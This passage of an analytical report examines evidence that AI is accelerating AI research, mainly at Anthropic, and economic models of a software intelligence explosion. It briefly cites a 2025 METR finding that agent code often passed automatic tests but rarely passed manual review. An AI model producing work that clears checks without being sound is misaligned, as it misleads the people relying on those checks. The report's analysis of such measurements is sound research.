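| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80 per cent in May 2026 |
| Merged code per person per day | 8 times the 2021–2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Labour uplift, by staff's own estimate | About 12 times in October 2026 |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | 26 per cent in August 2026 |
| Pace of overall progress | 1.9 times the earlier rate in the year to October 2026 |

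The measures are ordered from the weakest evidence of faster progress to the strongest. One measure can be high while the next is low, because coding is only part of research, and producing a better model takes more than research staff.

### Code written by AI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the company's merged code, meaning code added to its shared software. Before February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits. This must have changed how people work enormously, but the share measures only who wrote the code. Code still counts as Claude's even if a researcher spent an hour explaining what it should do and another hour checking it.

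Even if AI wrote perfect code instantly, it would save only the time people used to spend writing it. Suppose coding took a quarter of a researcher's time and AI now does all of it, with nothing to explain or check. The same work takes 75 per cent as long, so the researcher gets about a third more done (1 / 0.75 ≈ 1.33), even though AI's share of the code has risen from zero to 100 per cent.

The amount of code each person ships is somewhat better evidence, because it measures output. Thomas Kwa of METR estimated what the eightfold increase implied for research (Kwa 2026). Assuming each line was as good and as concise as before 2025, he found in every standard economic model he tried that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. He presented this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagreed. Claude had checked the mathematics, but no other person had.

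A simple formula shows how much depends on the assumption about quality. Suppose a researcher's output is

C^a × T^(1−a)

where C is the amount of useful code, T is everything else the researcher does, and a is the importance of code. If a is one third and T stays the same, eight times as much code doubles output, since the cube root of 8 is 2. But if AI takes four lines to do what a person did in one, useful code has only doubled, and output rises by just 26 per cent. People also ask for more when code costs almost nothing. They get extra charts and one-off tools that nobody would have bothered to write before, and the value of each additional line falls.

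Some older evidence suggests that quality is a problem. METR (2025) gave an agent a small set of real software tasks and found that its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed manual review. Models have improved a great deal since, and code at Anthropic presumably has to meet some standard before anyone merges it, but the line count alone cannot show whether that standard has stayed the same.

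### What developers say and what a trial found

METR's tasks came from its 2025 randomised trial, still the best-known attempt to measure directly how AI affects programmers' work. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

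The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took 119 minutes with it, but the developers thought it had taken 80, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

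The trial is a poor guide to how much AI helps programmers now, because it used tools from early 2025 and the developers knew their projects so well that an assistant had little to add. But it is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

By November 2025 METR (2025) was running a longer replication, and it published the first results in February 2026. Developers who returned from the original trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR did not trust these numbers either, because between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. AI would probably have helped most on those tasks, so the true saving was probably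 larger. METR decided to redesign the experiment. The developers' reluctance to work without AI is itself weak evidence of a speed-up.

Most of the evidence about the models of 2026 is self-reported. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people separately about speed and value. The median respondent claimed to work 3 times as fast with AI, but said it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. Much of the extra work must therefore have been worth less than the work people did before. With one wording, respondents put the increase in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. METR's own staff gave lower answers, perhaps because knowing about the trial makes people more cautious.

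Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains. In the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 times and a mean of over 3, according to a thread quoted by the LessWrong user wunan. A few people must have given very high answers to raise the mean that far above the median. METR (2026) reviewed a later staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticized the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing.

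The October estimate of around 12 times was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls that people had answered with little effort.

If staff overstated their speed by as much as the developers in the trial did, the true figure would be about 8. But nobody knows whether the bias is the same at this level, and the speedup has also become harder to measure. Someone who directs a dozen agents all day would need far longer to do the same work by hand. Without AI, that person would have chosen different work, probably more valuable than doing the agents' work by hand. The trend may be more informative than the level, because if the exaggeration stayed roughly constant, the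 doubling within a few months was real.

### Research that AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning Claude carries out the work under human supervision rather than assisting a person who is in charge of it. The share rose from below 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an error in how Claude judges its own role would affect every figure in the index.

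This measure is closer to the automation that an intelligence explosion requires, but it is also a poor guide to pace. Suppose the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of staff time and now takes none. Staff can then do 1 / 0.74, or 1.35 times as much. For them to do 12 times as much, AI would also have to make the remaining 74 per cent of the work go about nine times faster. That is possible, since Claude helps with work it doesn't lead, but it means that most of the self-reported gain would have to come from that help.

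OpenAI's automated research intern is similarly limited, because people still direct its work and set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in.

OpenAI also has a scale for AI self-improvement in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. In the 2025 version, a model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. "Critical" requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months. OpenAI reportedly gave a model the High rating in November 2026. If it did, and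 if the definition has not changed, the rating describes how much labour the model adds. That labour might barely speed up progress if the company is short of computing power for experiments, whereas one route to Critical depends on the pace of progress.

An experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), shows that agents can do the engineering for a research project and still fail at the research. In two tests, they gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results both times. The researchers repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

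The agents would have scored 100 per cent on the first measure in the table, but they produced no research that the authors would accept. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and people who have already answered a question may judge a different answer too harshly. Both models are also older than the ones behind Anthropic's October figures. Still, the result fits the view that agents in mid-2026 lacked research taste rather than coding ability.

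### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of these measures shows whether better models are arriving sooner. Earlier in 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. He considered an upward bend in benchmark results the clearest possible sign of an acceleration. METR looked for an acceleration inside Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

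The investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. METR's staff conducted about 15 interviews and worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter reproduces a summary of the data that METR could see:

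- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- the history of improvements in pre-training, reinforcement learning and the efficient use of chips
- computation used for training
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- staff surveys, code output and spending on agents
- internal documents about research that AI had carried out autonomously

In a few cases Anthropic withheld something that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

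The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate.

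The recent part of the trend includes three models that Anthropic had not released, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training finished in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

The confidence interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. With models from all developers included, the acceleration was 1.4 times. METR suggests this figure is lower either because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would make their later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first explanation would mean that METR's main figure is too high.

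METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the staff on the project held this view, though some disagreed. The team had not expected this result, because improvements get harder to find and past progress had relied on growing computing power. A large acceleration would therefore need some other input to grow remarkably fast.

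METR was confident that the computation used for training had not begun to grow faster, which makes AI's own labour the obvious candidate to explain the acceleration. But the late-2025 part of the acceleration probably had other causes, and METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of it by October 2026. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant and hardly at all by working alone, although there were signs that this would soon change.

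METR also looked for *bottlenecks*, shortages that would stop progress. It saw no evidence of an important one in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data or the computation for training and experiments. This finding alarmed people most, but METR was less sure of it than the headlines made it seem. Its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it was not confident in its latest conclusion.

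Several of the errors that METR considers possible would make its estimate too low. Some growth rates had risen again very recently, and AECI has at times risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects. The estimate could also be too high. AECI consists mostly of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate general improvement. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

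### What the public cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say which of them depended on missing evidence. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than they should on a question this important.

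Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check the work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he argued that describing exactly what was causing the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster too. The second reason is serious if the findings are right, but outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material it covers. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* noted that Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. Investors might well welcome a report of rapid progress.

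Mowshowitz takes the redactions as a hint that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together. So we shouldn't assume that all of the redacted evidence supports the conclusion.

### From 1.9 to 1.7

METR's figure of 1.9 covers every cause of faster progress. To find AI's own contribution, the AI Futures Project separated the extra progress from the old rate. At 1.9 times the old pace, the extra is 0.9. If AI is responsible for 80 per cent of that, progress with AI's help but without the other changes would run at

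1 + (0.9 × 0.8) = 1.72

times the old rate, which Lifland and colleagues round to 1.7. Their calculation adds the causes together. If the causes multiply one another instead, the answer is 1.9 to the power of 0.8, or 1.67, so this choice hardly matters. The two inputs matter much more. METR says that AI caused a majority of the acceleration, so its share could be little more than half:

| Overall pace | If AI caused 80 per cent of the extra | If AI caused 50 per cent |
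|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.5 (bottom of the confidence interval) | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 2.8 (top of the confidence interval) | 2.44 | 1.90 |

The forecasters who moved their dates after the report therefore relied on a number that could plausibly be between about 1.2 and 2.4.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much staff productivity affects the pace of progress. Suppose the pace rises as some fixed power of productivity. If staff really became 12 times as productive and progress became 1.7 times as fast, the power is about 0.21, and each doubling of productivity makes progress only 16 per cent faster. If the staff exaggerated and the true uplift was 3 times, the power is about 0.48, and each doubling makes progress 40 per cent faster. Doubting the self-reports is usually the sceptical position, but here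 it is more alarming, because if a small uplift has already produced this much acceleration, a large one would produce far more.

### Why Anthropic's own estimates were lower

Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In its August 2026 risk report, it reported a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September it still found no sustained twofold speed-up, although it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. In the system card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, it put the figure at 1.7 times.

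The private version of the August report, which METR had read, was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

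Mythos's unusual size probably doesn't explain the difference between Anthropic's figures and METR's. If it had caused a one-off jump, the measured acceleration should have shrunk as Anthropic added newer models, but the estimates rose from at least 1.5 to 1.7 and then 1.9. Larger models also normally take more computation to train, and METR had found no acceleration in training computation. Size may have contributed to the jump early in the year, but it doesn't explain why the November estimate was higher than September's.

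Differences in measurement explain more. METR said its figure was higher than the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 because it had included new unreleased models. Both 1.5 and 1.7 also lie within METR's confidence interval, so the numbers are close relative to their uncertainty. They seem to disagree mainly because Anthropic's threshold is 2. Anthropic also requires the speedup to be "sustained", which makes its test harder to pass because a company may have only recently reached twice its old pace.

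Anthropic and METR may also have been describing different quantities. Anthropic's statement in August was about how much AI was speeding up its research. The corresponding number is the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's report, which is also below 2, so Anthropic's "not yet" and METR's "around twice" could both be correct.

A low baseline is a more serious problem, because it would inflate both Anthropic's and METR's estimates. Epoch's own index of released models from all companies rose at a fairly steady pace until September 2026, with no sign of a doubling. OpenAI found only a small increase in its own pace. Anthropic may have pulled ahead by using AI better, with the evidence in models the public had not seen. Or it may have spent part of the year catching up, in which case some of the extra speed should disappear. Scores for the next few models from Anthropic and its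 competitors ought to show which explanation is right.

Whether Anthropic has passed 2 matters in practice because the company's safety policy uses dramatic acceleration as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main assessment, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Based on her own reading of the evidence and the policy, Cotra thought Anthropic had now crossed it. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

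## Models of AI research that accelerates itself

Anthropic's progress sped up in 2026 while the company was still adding computing power. A software intelligence explosion requires progress to keep accelerating even if the company stops buying chips and hiring researchers. Nobody has tested this, so people have turned to economic models of how research produces new ideas. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* noted that nobody had formally modelled smarter minds producing still smarter ones. Many such models now exist. Most start from the same short equation but differ in the numbers they use and in what they leave out.

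### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the original version in 1995:

g = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of software, or how much a given stock of chips can do with it, and g is its growth rate. L is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is smaller, the gain is less because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate from the same research effort halves once software is twice as good.

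In most industries L is a number of people. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. L is then proportional to A, which gives

g ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β) = A^(β(r−1)), where r = λ/β

Here, r stands for the returns to research effort. If r is below 1, the exponent is negative and each improvement slows the pace a little, though progress never stops entirely. With λ = 1 and r = 0.8, if software at first improves sixfold a year, its pace of improvement halves in about 2.2 years. If r is 1, the pace stays constant, and if r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

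Because A grows at rate g, the pace g itself grows at rate β(r−1)g. Solving that equation from a starting pace g₀ gives

g(t) = g₀ / (1 − β(r−1)g₀t)

The pace is ten times as fast as at the start when the bottom of the fraction has fallen to 0.1, so

t = 0.9 / (β(r−1)g₀)

Suppose λ is 1 and r is 1.5, so that β is 2/3 and β(r−1) is 1/3. Software that improves sixfold a year has a growth rate of ln 6, or 1.79, and the formula gives 0.9 / (0.333 × 1.79), or about 1.5 years. At threefold a year the growth rate is 1.10 and the wait is about 2.5 years. The answer changes a great deal with r:

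| r (with λ = 1) | Years to a tenfold pace, starting from sixfold a year | Starting from threefold a year | How much better software must get on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 100 times |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1,000 times |
| 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 1 million times |
| 1.1 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 100 billion times |
| 1 or less | Never | Never | |

The last column matters because software cannot improve without limit. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that once AI can fully automate AI research, efficiency could still rise by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching effective limits. Reaching a tenfold pace takes three of those factors if r is 1.5 but eleven if r is 1.1, in which case software might reach its limits first.

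Taken literally, the formula also implies that software becomes infinitely good soon after the pace has risen tenfold. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field believes this. People who use such models claim only that the curve may fit for a while before other factors dominate.

Chan and colleagues do a similar calculation in the supplement to their article. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that software now doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months, or about 6.3-fold a year. Each doubling then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, and the pace rises tenfold after about 17 months. The formula above gives 15 months for the same inputs, because it uses 4.5 months as the doubling time at the initial pace, which starts to rise immediately, while Chan and colleagues use it as the actual length of the first doubling. The choice of λ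 makes a bigger difference. Most of these models cap it at 1, because a higher value would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Keeping r the same but setting λ to 1 lengthens the wait from 15 months to 21.

All these versions assume that AI already does all the research, that doubling efficiency helps as much as doubling the number of researchers, and that r stays the same while software becomes hundreds of times better. They also leave out any shortage of data or of chips for experiments.

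The calculation may overstate the wait because it starts from today's pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that AI uses roughly 500,000 on a task that would take a researcher one day. That output would match the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Replacing a few thousand people with millions of equally good AIs would presumably speed up research at once, before any feedback began. The size of the speed-up is unclear, because the Jones model was built for economies that grow by a few per cent a year and implies that unlimited researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes.

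### Estimates of r

When effort and software both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) used this relationship to estimate r for three fields of AI. They measured effort by the number of papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, and compared it with existing estimates of how fast each field's software had improved. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals were 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, so only the language model interval is entirely above 1.

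Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that does not depend on papers. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on computation grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computation two-thirds of the weight because they guessed that it took about two-thirds of the research budget. On a logarithmic scale, combined research input then grew by about 1.15 a year and software by about 1.1, which puts r at 0.96, this time just below the threshold of 1.

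*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists other published figures. The lowest central estimate is 0.83, from computer chess, and the highest range is 1 to 4, from Forethought.

Ho and Whitfill have little confidence in their own data. Language models use residual connections, which pass information past layers of a neural network and owe a great deal to computer vision research that a count of language papers misses. Adding neighbouring fields that grew more slowly would raise r, because the same progress would then have come from fewer doublings of effort. Chan and colleagues describe an error in the opposite direction. Software and computing power grew together for years, and some ideas, including the transformer design behind today's language models, help large models far more than small ones. Part of the progress attributed to researchers in these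 estimates may therefore have come from greater computing power, in which case r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing.

### What diminishing returns did to one forecast

The growing difficulty of research also matters before AI takes over the work. If λ is 1 and r is 1.5, software that has become six times better takes 3.3 times as much effort to improve at the same rate. A company whose AI made its researchers 3.3 times as productive over that period would progress no faster than before. A forecaster who left out this growing difficulty, β, would conclude that progress had become 3.3 times as fast.

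The AI Futures Project corrected an omission of this kind in its December 2025 revision, and by Wiblin's account the correction moved its dates back by one to two years. That shift came from changing the equations, not from news about AI, yet it was at least as large as the shift in Kokotajlo's forecast after METR reported on Anthropic the following November.

### Experiments and chips

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, but in a software intelligence explosion the number of chips stays fixed while the number of AI researchers grows rapidly. Ho and Whitfill illustrate the possible effect in an appendix, using a standard economic model in which computation accounts for two-thirds of research input. In this model, growth in labour alone contributes only a third as much as equal growth in both inputs. This lowers their estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the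 OpenAI figure to 0.3. Only the very top of the interval for language models stays above 1.

That result depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. A cleverer researcher may choose better experiments or learn as much from smaller ones. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, labour can make up for a shortage of computation and the full value of r applies. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of computation caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are.

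In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ, which measures how easily companies can substitute computation for researchers. Between 2014 and 2024, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so companies should have moved heavily towards computation if the two are easy to swap. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Each 1 per cent rise in pay relative to the price of computation went with about 2.6 per cent more computation per employee. A σ this high would make an intelligence explosion possible.

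Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Such experiments have become more expensive as models have grown. The estimate was then −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, so an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. If they did, even a fixed team of humans would keep accelerating, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

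The two estimates are very different, and the data cannot show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computation each company used for research. A news report said that OpenAI's research computation in 2024 cost a third as much as its training, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. In effect, they assumed that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. They acknowledge that if this number did change, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

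Other evidence bears on whether small experiments are good enough. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computation to find and confirm. Tadepalli cites a study that retrained older language-model designs with and without particular innovations. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depended on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and the rest contributed a factor of about 2.6. But Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and that AI might improve those predictions. It is an open question which kind of improvement AI researchers would find with a fixed stock of chips.

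A limit on the speed of research can also be high enough to allow an explosion. Tom Davidson of Forethought calculated such a limit in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, using a parameter, ρ, equal to (σ − 1)/σ, which is negative when σ is below 1. If computation and labour start out equally important, unlimited labour can raise research effort by at most a factor of 2^(1/|ρ|). When ρ is −0.2, that factor is 32, and Davidson gives a speed-up of about 30. This model rules out runaway growth, but a single year could still bring as much progress as decades at the old pace.

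The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ, though. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff used −0.5 because that value fitted the most similar cases elsewhere in the economy. With the same equal weights, a ρ of −0.5 would limit the gain to a factor of four.

### Tasks that only people can do

Any part of research that AI can't do could also hold back the rest. Chan and colleagues found no data on which tasks will resist automation, so the evidence is theoretical. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold for explosive growth at 13 per cent of tasks automated, but it assumes that the remaining tasks cannot hold back the rest. If they can, each additional AI worker adds less, and growth trails off unless AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

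Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, builds such bottlenecks into the model. He objects that the usual version treats enough copies of a weak AI as equal to a strong one. By the same logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides AI progress into *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency*, how much research it does per unit of computation on those tasks.

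In his model an explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If AI's efficiency soared while its range of tasks stayed the same, people would become the bottleneck. The most that research could rise, with unlimited AI labour on every task AI can do, is

(1 / share of tasks left to people)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ describes how well extra output on one task can make up for too little on another. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit is about sixfold when AI can do half the tasks and about 370-fold when it can do nine-tenths. If no task can stand in for another, the limits are twofold and tenfold. In the opposite case, where AI could do more kinds of task but became no more efficient, the same chips would provide the same amount of AI labour, spread over more work.

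Tadepalli estimates a separate return for each part, and both must exceed 1:

| | Central estimate | 95 per cent interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56 per cent |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85 per cent |
| Both | | | 49 per cent |

Both conditions were met in 49 per cent of simulations when he drew the inputs from ranges meant to span the published evidence. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. He is more confident in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower return in 80 per cent of simulations.

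Tadepalli's figure for how fast efficiency improves is uncertain, because the four estimates he combined range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. Research staff grew at 0.86 a year, so the lowest estimate alone would make the return 0.1 and the highest would make it 1.4. The lowest comes from the study of older designs and counts only the gains that didn't depend on scale. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency improvement would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all his other inputs together.

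The capability figure is probably less reliable than it looks. Tadepalli assumed that a model can do every task shorter than its METR time horizon and none that is longer. He then used the lengths of 96 METR tasks to calculate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. But METR's results for GPT-5 and OpenAI's own records both show that success also depends on the kind of work. If models can't do some kinds of research, whatever the length of the task, the share left to people will stop shrinking even as the horizon keeps growing. Tadepalli's model also leaves out two important possibilities: a shortage of chips for experiments, which would slow research, and AI with better research taste than any human, which would speed it up.

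### Training time and data

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't shorten the run. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, the second 3.4 and the third 2.6. From the third onwards, each doubling takes less time than a three-month training run.

One way round this, Chan and colleagues suggest, is for companies to keep improving a model they have already trained. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reply that better algorithms also make training runs and experiments more efficient, so both could get shorter as software improves. This answers only part of the objection, because a company whose training becomes twice as efficient can train an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the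 same time, but cannot get the full benefit of both.

Ord's paper examines the *generation time*, which is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes. He shows that AI can reach infinite ability at a finite date, as the simple equation predicts for r above 1, only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. A minimum training time would therefore rule this out, however large each improvement is, but growth could still be faster than exponential and fast enough to be dangerous. For example, suppose a new generation arrives every three months, and the first doubles the quality of software, the second improves it fourfold, the third 16-fold and the fourth 256-fold. Software would be more than 30,000 times better after a year.

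Ord also points out that most of these models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence. He regards them as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could work on intelligence whenever that was more productive.

Data may run short before chips do. Chan and colleagues project that internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of AI progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is more capable than they are. Models can avoid this shortage by learning from their own attempts at tasks where a computer can check the result, which include part of AI research.

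Ho and Whitfill add that nobody knows how much past software progress came from better data. If most of it did, an explosion based on algorithms looks less likely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites contrary evidence from an earlier analysis, which found that most algorithmic progress had let models learn more from the same data.

### A feedback loop below the threshold

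Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists, ask how strongly AI was already feeding back into its own development in 2026, without assuming that it had taken over all research. They also ask whether this feedback was enough for what they call *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in staff or chips. Chan and colleagues treat such acceleration as a necessary condition for a software intelligence explosion.

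Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates by itself if

a + (b × d) > 1

where a is the effect of the present level of algorithms on the amount of new improvement, b is the effect of better algorithms on AI's capabilities, and d is the effect of greater capabilities on the amount of new improvement. In the notation of the growth equation, a equals 1 − β. If AI does all the research, and capabilities mean the number of AI researchers, b is 1 and d equals λ. The condition becomes 1 − β + λ > 1, which is the same as r > 1. The advantage of the longer version is that it also applies to partial automation. With β at 2/3, a is 1/3, so b × d must exceed 2/3. If it is only 1/2, AI really does speed up its own development, but the effect fades.

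Cunningham and colleagues measured capabilities in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimated that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers implied a gain of about 9 per cent per point since coding agents came out. The index rises by about 14 points a year, so research productivity would more than triple in a year at 9 per cent per point and rise sevenfold at 15 per cent.

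The comparison is rough. Two members of the team, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, called the calibration "very loose" in a July note for METR (2026). The 9 per cent comes from the kind of self-report that METR's trial of programmers gave reason to distrust. It measures how fast the reported help grows with each point, so exaggeration by a constant factor would not affect it, but exaggeration that increased with each new model would make it too high. The figure has also been rising, and the paper does not rule out that it will soon pass 15 per cent.

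This estimate predates METR's report on Anthropic but does not conflict with it. A company can speed up considerably while its chips and staff are growing, even if its feedback loop is too weak to sustain the acceleration without that growth. Passing the threshold would not guarantee an explosion, because the elasticities can change. AI progress might accelerate by itself for a while, then slow down when limited by experiments, data or tasks reserved for people. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at optimising AI systems but improves much more slowly at other valuable work.

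Better evidence would have to come largely from the companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff and different uses of computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. Such an experiment would directly test whether researchers' ingenuity can make up for less computing power, but only someone able to pay for a full-sized training run could check whether the discoveries still work in the largest models.

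## What the heads of AI companies claimed

Economic models cannot yet show whether AI research would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, and AI companies hold most of the data that could help. Their leaders see that data, along with AI models that nobody outside the companies has used, so forecasters and journalists treat what they say as evidence. But they also have a stake in what they say, because they need investors to believe in rapid progress. It therefore matters exactly what they said and what happened afterward.

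### The dates they gave in 2025

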